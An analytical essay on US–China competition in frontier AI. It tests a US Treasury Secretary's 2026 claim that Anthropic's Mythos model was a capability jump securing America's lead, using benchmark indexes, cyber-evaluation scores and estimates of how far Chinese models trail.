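# US–China competition over frontier AI: does a sudden capability jump secure the lead?

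## What Bessent claimed and what the dispute turns on

The United States and China lead the world in AI, and American companies have so far built the most capable systems. Officials in Washington regard that lead as a matter of national security. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic was giving a few selected organizations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that Mythos had put the United States at a level China would struggle to reach.

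Bessent made the argument on April 14 in Washington, in a public interview with the editor of the Wall Street Journal's editorial page, recorded as *Paul Gigot in Conversation with U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent*. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, he called Mythos "a step function change in abilities", meaning a sudden jump to a new level. He said progress goes from "x to the 10th power to x to the 12th", after which it is "very difficult to catch up". He dismissed a suggestion that China was closing in fast, but he put the American lead at only three to six months. He also said that the US share of the world's computing power had risen from between 30 and 40 percent to between 50 and 60 percent, and that studies he had seen put it at 70 or 80 percent within a few years.

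A lead of three to six months does not sound very difficult to close. Bessent's wording was also loose. Ten days later he used "step function" to describe American progress on rare-earth minerals, in an interview quoted in the forum post *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's priorities*. The idea behind the phrase still deserves a careful reading, because he has built on it ever since.

### From April to November

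Bessent described the stakes in stronger terms as the year went on. The Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans* quotes him as saying in April that if America does not win in AI, "then it's game over". *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that on June 23, at the Economic Club of New York, he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, above safety and job losses. The Treasury's published text, *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent at The Economic Club*, is milder. It lists AI with semiconductors, shipbuilding, pharmaceuticals and several other industries as "sources of national power" in which America must lead.

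By September, Bessent was saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Gonzalez, in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026), read an accompanying remark, that "nothing else would matter", as a sign that Washington worries Beijing may be catching up. That reading seems right, because there would be less cause for alarm in September if catching up were as hard as Bessent said in April.

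On May 14, during a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping in Beijing, Bessent extended his claim to Google and OpenAI, predicting similar "step function" gains from both, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). This helps his case because three American companies at the new level would make the national lead more secure than one would. But if Google and OpenAI can repeat Anthropic's jump within months, it is probably not so hard to repeat, and China must be held back by something that those two companies have and Chinese companies lack.

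Bessent points to computing power as the basis for a US lead. In Dallas in September, he gave firmer numbers than in April, saying that the US held 50 percent of the world total in 2025 and will hold 80 percent by 2028, against 15 percent for China. IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026) also quotes his view that Chinese central planning of AI "will never work".

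Bessent was negotiating with China while he issued these warnings. In May he told CNBC that Washington could hold "wholesome discussions" on AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead", and he doubted that the same talks would happen if China were as far ahead (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). In September he told Curi and Caputo that the United States "remains the leader in AI" and was open to discussing shared risks (*Scoop*, 2026). Days later he proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, in talks that did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). On November 10 he described a standing US–China dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred word for advanced AI, but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences (The Straits Times, *US and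 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He made no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

### Who else argues this way

Many American officials share Bessent's view of the stakes. Trump said on September 13 that "whoever wins AI wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said around the same time that losing the edge to China would be a national security threat, though he also wanted some guardrails (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche said the country cannot lose the race and promised action against Chinese individuals and companies that steal from American technology businesses (IANS, *US cannot lose AI race to China*, 2026).

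Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in June that AI "has the ability to create superpowers", and Senator Jim Banks called the race moral as well as economic and military. Both were speaking at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). Two weeks earlier, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) described bipartisan support at a congressional hearing for keeping the American lead.

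These statements are about how much the lead matters. The officials who give numbers are less confident than Bessent was in April that it is safe. David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", said in June that the US had a lead of six to nine months and could lose it through overregulation, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, estimated the lead at about six months at an October forum, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). So a Republican appointee and a Democratic one roughly agree with Bessent on the length of the lead, but neither treats it as secure. His claim that a jump makes catching up hard is much less widely shared.

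### What it means to lead

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A model can therefore be at the frontier in spring and well behind it by winter without having changed. Lag is the length of time by which one country's best model trails the other's.

Compute means the chips and data-center capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. A country short of compute may therefore have trouble both building a strong model and serving it to many users.

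An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Once the weights are posted, the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and posted its weights later that month. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy think tank, judged it the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese model in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

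All of this concerns technical leads, meaning whose model is better and by how much. Strategic leadership is a country's ability to obtain political, military or economic outcomes that rivals cannot block. Bessent tends to treat the two as the same. His one concrete example of a technical lead producing strategic leadership is that China agreed to talks because America was ahead. That is possible, but there is little evidence for it. Beijing has its own reasons to want talks, including the danger that criminals or terrorists get hold of powerful models, and Bessent himself named addressing that danger as a purpose of the May protocol. China's foreign ministry described the two countries that month as "two leading AI powers" with a shared task, which does not suggest that China felt outmatched. In September it rejected American companies' calls to slow down. By November, Washington had secured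 an exchange of testing methods and a channel for reporting serious incidents, which both sides might have wanted anyway.

### The arithmetic of x to the 12th

Bessent gave no unit for x, so his figures can only illustrate a pattern of growth. Going from x¹⁰ to x¹² multiplies the starting amount by x². If x is 10, the step is a hundredfold gain. (If x is 2, it is only fourfold.)

In the hundredfold case, a follower that starts where the leader was just before the step and improves tenfold a year reaches the leader's present level in two years, since 10 × 10 = 100. More generally, the wait in years is log R / log g, where R is the ratio between leader and follower and g is the factor by which the follower improves each year. For a given g, the wait depends only on R, so this follower needs the same two years to match a step from 10² to 10⁴ as a step from 10¹⁰ to 10¹².

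The leader will not stand still, of course. Here is what happens if both sides improve tenfold a year from then on:

| Years after the step | Leader | Follower | Absolute gap | Ratio | Years the follower needs to reach the leader's level of that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ | 990 billion | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 10¹³ | 10¹¹ | 9.9 trillion | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 10¹⁴ | 10¹² | 99 trillion | 100 | 2 |

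The follower stays two years behind throughout, even though the absolute gap grows tenfold every year and the leader appears to be pulling away. The follower never draws level, but catching up doesn't get harder.

Catching up gets harder over time only if the leader improves faster than the follower. If the leader improves twentyfold a year and the follower tenfold, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level grows from 2 years to 2.3 after one year and 2.6 after two. If those rates are reversed, the follower draws level in a little under seven years. If the follower improves a hundredfold a year and the leader tenfold, perhaps because copying is quicker than inventing, the follower draws level in two. Whether the follower catches up therefore depends on the rates of improvement, which can't be inferred from Bessent's exponents.

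The same arithmetic does offer a way to reconcile his short lead with his confidence. Suppose that China was six months behind before Mythos and that both countries were improving tenfold a year. On the day after a hundredfold jump, the best Chinese model still matches the best American model of six months earlier, so the backward-looking gap is still six months. But the forward-looking gap, which is the time China will need to match today's best American model, has grown from six months to two and a half years. The lead can therefore be correctly described as either months or years, depending on which gap is measured.

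This version of Bessent's argument is consistent with his numbers.

The claim holds only if Mythos really was a jump of about that size, which has to be checked against test results, and if Chinese developers close the gap at their ordinary pace. If they can copy the advance or make a jump of their own, the lead will be shorter than two and a half years.

### Five links, and two objections

Put in order, the case that a sudden jump secures the American lead has five links:

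1. A jump occurred. Mythos was well above what the earlier trend would have delivered by that date.
2. The jump opened a lead. Chinese developers did not have the same capability, or nearly have it.
3. The lead lasts or widens.
4. The United States can turn the lead into political, military or economic power.
5. Rivals cannot undo that power, whether by copying the technology, defending against it or applying pressure elsewhere.

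Each link depends on the ones before it, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each link an 80 percent chance of holding if the previous ones do should give the whole chain about 33 percent.

Bessent's April remarks were mostly about the jump and the lead. His compute figures are much better evidence than his exponents that the lead will last, because compute affects how fast each side can improve. He projects that the United States will have more than five times China's compute in 2028. When he says "game over" and "no day after tomorrow", he assumes that a lead brings power and that rivals cannot undo it, but he has offered little support for this beyond the example of the talks.

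One group of critics disputes that the lead would last, because capabilities spread to rival countries, a process called diffusion. Rivals can read published research, steal secrets, or train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. They can also develop a capability independently once they know it is possible. Blanche's promise to pursue Chinese technology thieves suggests that the administration takes at least part of this argument seriously. Kimi K3 is the sort of case these critics have in mind. Three months after Bessent's remarks, Moonshot claimed that the model performed comparably to the best American ones. McGuire did not take that claim at face value, and a company's account of its own product is weak evidence, but the weights were available for anyone to test.

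The other objection is that national power comes mainly from adoption, the spread of a technology through a country's own firms, government and armed forces, and much less from inventing it first. This objection would apply even if the lead lasted for years. It makes Mythos an awkward example for Bessent, since hardly anyone could use it in April. He has made a similar point about individuals, telling the students in Dallas that AI would probably not take their jobs but that "someone who knows how to use AI" would. If the same is true of countries, the United States could have the best model and gain little from it while its hospitals, factories and government departments were still learning to use the previous year's.

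## Whether Mythos broke the trend of AI progress

Bessent's argument starts from the claim that Mythos was a jump. Every record-breaking model improves on the last, so whether a gain is a jump depends on the usual pace of progress. One way to measure a jump is to divide the gain over the previous best result by the earlier yearly rate of progress, which expresses the gain in years of normal progress. Subtracting the time since the previous best result gives how early the new one came.

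AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, applied this measure to the history of technology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). In its worked example, a record stands at 600 units and normally rises by two units a year. If someone reaches 800 five years later, the 200-unit gain is 100 years of progress at the usual rate, so the result came 95 years early. The group counted anything over ten years as substantial and anything over a hundred as large. It also judged whether each earlier trend was clear enough to call the break "robust".

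Of the 38 trends the group examined, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, but only ten events produced large, robust jumps. The atomic bomb was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. Such cases are rare. On average, 1.4 percent of new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps, and even that figure is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. They found no ten-year jump in the study's two AI trends, which were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that a program called AlexNet won in 2012. AI Impacts' related article, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, puts the largest step in a chess trend, in 2007, at a little over five years.

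Some jumps also began a period of faster progress. In 1987, a new superconductor beat the temperature record by as much as 140 years of progress at the previous rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41 before the jump. A one-time jump and a faster rate of progress have different consequences for a rival, so both are worth checking for.

A ten-year threshold is too coarse for the race with China, because even a six-month jump would at least double a lead of three to six months.

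### Mythos on a general index

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since then it has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up at around that time on three of the four measures it examined.

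When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, Epoch's trend line was at about 159.5. In the earlier reading of Bessent's exponents, the hundredfold step equaled two years of progress. A jump of that size would have put Mythos near 188.

Epoch's published data have no score for Mythos Preview, but *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, estimated one from the test results that Anthropic had released. It arrived at 160.35 using the tests in Epoch's index, and at 161.5 after swapping in a better software test and adding a few others. Here is what those estimates imply at 14 points a year:

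| Compared with | Gain in points | Months of normal progress | Months elapsed | Jump in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI, March 5), the best American model until then | 1.8 to 3.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.1 | about 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 5), Anthropic's own previous best | 5.4 to 6.5 | 4.6 to 5.6 | 2.0 | about 2.5 to 3.5 |

The jump was much larger for Anthropic than for the United States. Opus 4.6 was about three months behind OpenAI's best model, so part of Anthropic's gain was catching up. Only the US jump, in the first row, matters for a contest between countries.

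Half a month to a month and a half is also well within the noise. Epoch's 90 percent range for GPT-5.4 Pro's score alone is about five points wide, which equals more than four months of progress, and a new record in early April would have had to be about 164 points to fall outside the trend's predicted range. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that the model is one to two months ahead of trend, with a plausible range from one month behind to four and a half months ahead. Its higher estimate depends partly on a software test whose solutions Mythos may have memorized in training.

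The best evidence for a bigger jump comes from Anthropic. In the system card, the technical report that accompanied the model, the company used its own version of Epoch's index, built mostly on internal tests. Scores rose at a steady rate until Mythos Preview, then 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where Anthropic placed the change in slope. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, used the highest ratio to estimate that two months had brought 8.6 months of progress. The post also estimated a gain of about 8 points from the two scores on Anthropic's chart, which is closer to six months of progress.

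I'd be wrong to treat the steepest slope as a trend, since it rests on little more than the difference between two models.

Anthropic cautioned that most of its tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes the model's score uncertain, and that a different selection of tests could raise or lower it. The company also did not know whether later models would continue improving at the faster rate.

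### The cyber results

The evidence for a jump is much stronger in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published comparable scores in July, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). These are percentages, from versions of the models with some of their safeguards switched off:

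| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws into working attacks | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF Archive | Hacking puzzles | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad science problems | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
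| OTIS AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

Mythos Preview has a large lead on ExploitBench, even over Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released seven weeks later. In science and mathematics the three models score close together, partly because a test on which every model scores above 95 percent can't show which is ahead. FrontierScience leaves more room for differences, and the lead there is about four points, with a margin of error of about three points on each score.

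Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index to estimate how many months ahead of the trend each model was. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent range: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (range: 1 to 5 months).

A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had put the jump in cyber capabilities at less than one month of progress for Mythos Preview and slightly more for GPT-5.5. The disagreement is mostly about which tests can still separate the best models. The May analysis relied heavily on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, where Mythos Preview scored 83 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 82. Epoch suspects that models have nearly reached the ceiling on CyberGym, and its own index includes newer and harder tests. Epoch also notes that some early comparisons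 used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. For these reasons, Epoch's figure is better, though its range is wide.

Most of the tests in Epoch's index measure exploit development, the process of turning a known flaw into a working attack. Whether Mythos Preview was also a jump in finding flaws is less clear. In April, 21 large organizations disclosed 142 percent more serious flaws than the 2025 average, and in May they disclosed 262 percent more, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to fund the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

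Mythos Preview was probably several months ahead of the trend in one important skill, exploit development. If China was six months behind in that skill before April and kept to its ordinary pace, a seven-month jump would leave it needing thirteen months to match Mythos Preview.

### One step or several

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CAISI's hacking puzzles, trailed it badly on ExploitBench, and nearly matched it on AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. On Epoch's general index, the Pro version of GPT-5.5 scored 161.7, slightly above the higher of the two estimates for Mythos Preview.

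Two companies reached roughly the same level of capability within weeks of each other, which suggests a shared cause more than a secret that only Anthropic had. Model size is a likely candidate. *Claude Mythos #3*, a commentary on the system card, argues that a model larger than Anthropic's earlier ones should land above the trend because it gains from its size as well as from progress over time. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, cited in the forum post on Anthropic's index, guessed that both companies had scaled up or improved pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. Anthropic credits human research for the gains it could identify but keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't determine the cause.

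Smooth progress also looks like a series of steps because a company may improve its models every week, but the public sees only the ones it announces. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's o1 gained 6 points over the previous best in December 2024. Mythos Preview gained at most about half as much over GPT-5.4 Pro. Mythos Preview also looks earlier relative to other models because, as *How good is Mythos?* notes, it is dated from its public announcement, while they are dated from general release.

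Long tasks can exaggerate progress in another way, because a model must get through every step to finish. AISI's simulated network attack has 32 steps. Suppose every step is equally hard and independent of the others. A model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time will then finish 0.9³², or about 3 percent, of its attempts. At 96 percent per step, it will finish about 27 percent. A modest improvement in reliability therefore looks like a new ability. Something like this seems to have happened with Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack, which finished three of its ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had never finished, but its best attempt had reached step 28. GPT-5.5 finished two of ten.

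This doesn't explain Mythos Preview's 16-point lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. That test gives partial credit for each of 16 stages of control over the target, so a model that reaches most of them still scores well.

### What later models did to the trend

Record-holders after Mythos Preview scored close to the old trend line, whereas a permanent jump in the frontier should have kept them well above it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on Epoch's index in June, half a point above the line, and no model in Epoch's data beat it before mid-August, when the line had reached 164.5. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September. The line had reached roughly the same level by then.

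The cyber lead didn't last long either. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5, which followed in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, about five months after Mythos Preview led that test by a wide margin. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the general index for about a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that no model since has led for as long.

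The evidence better supports a lasting increase in the pace of progress than a one-time jump. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, the speed-up began about half a year before Mythos Preview.

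The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other developers' models. Other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

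A lasting speedup would support Bessent's argument more than the April jump does, as long as Chinese developers do not speed up too.

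## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to eleven months, mostly because people measure different things. Each estimate should therefore be reported with its method.

### Looking back and looking ahead

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two gaps that headlines usually conflate. The backward-looking gap is what people normally mean by China's lag, and researchers can calculate it from past test results. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level, so it has to be forecast. The two gaps are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate.

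A jump pulls them apart, and the backward-looking gap takes months to register it. Suppose that the follower is six months behind when the leader makes a jump worth seven months of normal progress, about the size of the central estimate for Mythos Preview in hacking. Both sides then carry on at their old pace:

| Months after the jump | Backward-looking gap (months) | Forward-looking gap (months) |
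|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 6 | 6 | 13 |
| 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 13 | 13 | 13 |

For the first six months after the jump, the follower is still working through levels the leader reached before it, so the backward-looking gap stays at six months. The follower then has to cross the levels the leader skipped. Because the leader passed all of those on the same day, the gap grows by a month every month until it reaches 13 months.

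Measurements from the summer of 2026 are therefore a poor test of Bessent's claim. If a Chinese model matches an American one from February, we can't infer how long China will need to match one from April. AISI warned in July that its own results do not predict whether open-weight models will replicate the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

### From test scores to months

To find out which American model a Chinese model matches, an evaluator has to combine many tests of unequal difficulty. CAISI and Epoch AI both do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate both each student's ability and each question's difficulty. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks.

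In its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the agency used the simplest version. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

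On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and V4 Pro's are about 1 to 14, which is a success rate of about 7 percent.

The same 460-point difference in ability can produce a gap in success rates of 43 percentage points on a harder task and about one percentage point on an easy one. Where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99 percent of the time, V4 Pro succeeds 88 percent of the time, and where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, V4 Pro succeeds 98.6 percent of the time.

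Epoch AI's index also estimates how steeply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. Most benchmarks stop being useful after one to three years because the best models score near the maximum, so Epoch AI uses this method to put old and new benchmarks on a single scale.

The last step is to look up when the American frontier passed the Chinese model's score. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model usually scores between two American ones. The later of the two gives a low estimate of the lag and the earlier one a high estimate. Some analysts fit a trend line through each country's record-holders and measure the distance between the lines, which smooths out the steps but can hide a real change of pace.

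### What the measurements show

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The newest models in the data are from December 2025, so the average does not include Mythos Preview.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones and found an average lag of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this is a rough guide to the gap between China and the US. If open-weight models improve at the frontier's usual 14 points a year, they will need about seven months to close that gap. So the time needed to catch up was probably longer than the measured lag even on Epoch's general index, where the April jump was small.

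CAISI's May evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. That estimate is fair for DeepSeek but probably overstates China's lag, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scores 151.0 in Epoch AI's data, compared with 149.2 for V4 Pro. The American frontier passed 151.0 between October and November 2025, so China trailed by five to six and a half months in April.

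In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. It judged the model's cyber skills to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months.

AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. On the simulated network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI gives less weight to the network attack result because it comes from fewer tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured internally a gap of 6 to 10 months.

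Some widely quoted figures give the American lead as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put it at 2.7 percent on a public leaderboard. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 in May and an average of 10 to 15 over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-owned China Daily was reporting a gap of around 3 percent, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

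| Date | Source | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, general index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| January to September 2025 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| From January 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months on average |
| 2026 | Stanford's AI Index | Public leaderboard | 2.7 percent |
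| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | about 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Model performance | 6 percent |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch's general index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
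| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Model performance | around 3 percent |

The percentages are the least useful numbers here because they depend on the scale. In the summer, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.2 a score of 53 on its index, 15 percent below the 62 that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored on the same version. The firm's *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* uses a later version with different tests. On that version, GLM-5.2 scores 34 and Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, scores 53, a gap of 36 percent. The gap grew partly because Anthropic's model had improved, but largely because the tests had changed.

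The estimates in months are more consistent. CAISI, AISI and Epoch all show that the lag had shrunk by about two months by mid-2026. But the frontier now advances more each month. In early 2024, Epoch's frontier was rising by 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag equalled 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, a five-month lag equals nearly 6. China has probably fallen further behind in capability even though its lag in months has shrunk.

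Most of these figures also slightly understate China's lag because they measure it on the day a Chinese model comes out, when it is shortest. The lag then grows until the next good Chinese release.

### Did Kimi K3 erase the lead?

The strongest claim that China had caught up came after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared, "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months. The article's headline put the new gap at a couple of weeks.

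Artificial Analysis ranked the Chinese model K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released five weeks earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released one week earlier. On Arena, where people compare two models' work and vote for the better one, K3 ranked first for building web pages, with a rating of 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631, The Decoder reports. If Arena's ratings follow the usual chess-style scale, on which a 400-point lead means tenfold odds of winning, voters would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time.

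Moonshot itself was more modest than the headlines. The company conceded that K3's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) also pointed out that the rankings left out an important model, Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

How far K3 trailed the American frontier depends heavily on the index. scaling01 put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. The gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. The estimates differ mainly because the indexes use different tests. Agent work and short coding problems, K3's best subjects, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. K3 solved about 39 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models solve close to 90 percent.

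Epoch's index is the better guide to overall ability because it accounts for the difficulty of each test and does not rely on anyone's choice of weights. K3's score in early September was 157.3, still between the same two American models from February and March. The 90 percent range, 154.7 to 159.7, implies a lag of roughly three to seven months. Commentators who looked at a wider range of evidence gave similar estimates. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, suggested three to five months, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, said at least four, with a best guess of six.

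K3 narrowed the American lead but did not erase it. In web design, and perhaps in some other kinds of coding, it had caught up with the best public models.

AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3's hacking skills and published the results a week after its release, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, whose 41 flaws are all in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. K3 achieved this on none of the flaws, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20.

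The gap between zero and 20 exaggerates the difference in skill, because a model that nearly completes an exploit counts as a failure just like one that barely starts. With partial credit, K3 scored 32 percent, above GLM-5.2's 24 and not so far below the 38 that Opus 4.8 scored in CAISI's earlier tests. But a nearly complete exploit may be little use to an attacker, so the zero is still informative.

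In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes called the assessment preliminary because K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run and its overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench.

### Whether any Chinese model has matched Mythos Preview

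As of December 5, eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no evaluator appears to have published a result showing that a Chinese model matches it in general ability or exploit development.

In early September, the highest Chinese scores on Epoch's index were 157.3 for K3 and 156.4 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The estimates for Mythos Preview are 160.35 and 161.5, both above the top of K3's range. Mythos Preview's margin of error is also wide, so a tie in general ability is possible. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, 25 points more than K3, and that gap is much harder to explain away.

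Chinese models have drawn level on some narrower measures:

- *Competition mathematics.* GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 percent on problems from a Stanford tournament for high-school students, and Mythos Preview scored 95.0, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. But nearly every recent model does about this well.
- *Web pages.* K3 beat Fable 5, which scores slightly above the estimates for Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. K3 would probably have beaten Mythos Preview as well, had Arena been able to rank it.
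- *Finishing the simulated network attack.* K3 did it once in ten attempts and Mythos Preview three times. Ten attempts are too few to tell those rates apart, so K3 may have come close to Mythos Preview on this test within about three months.

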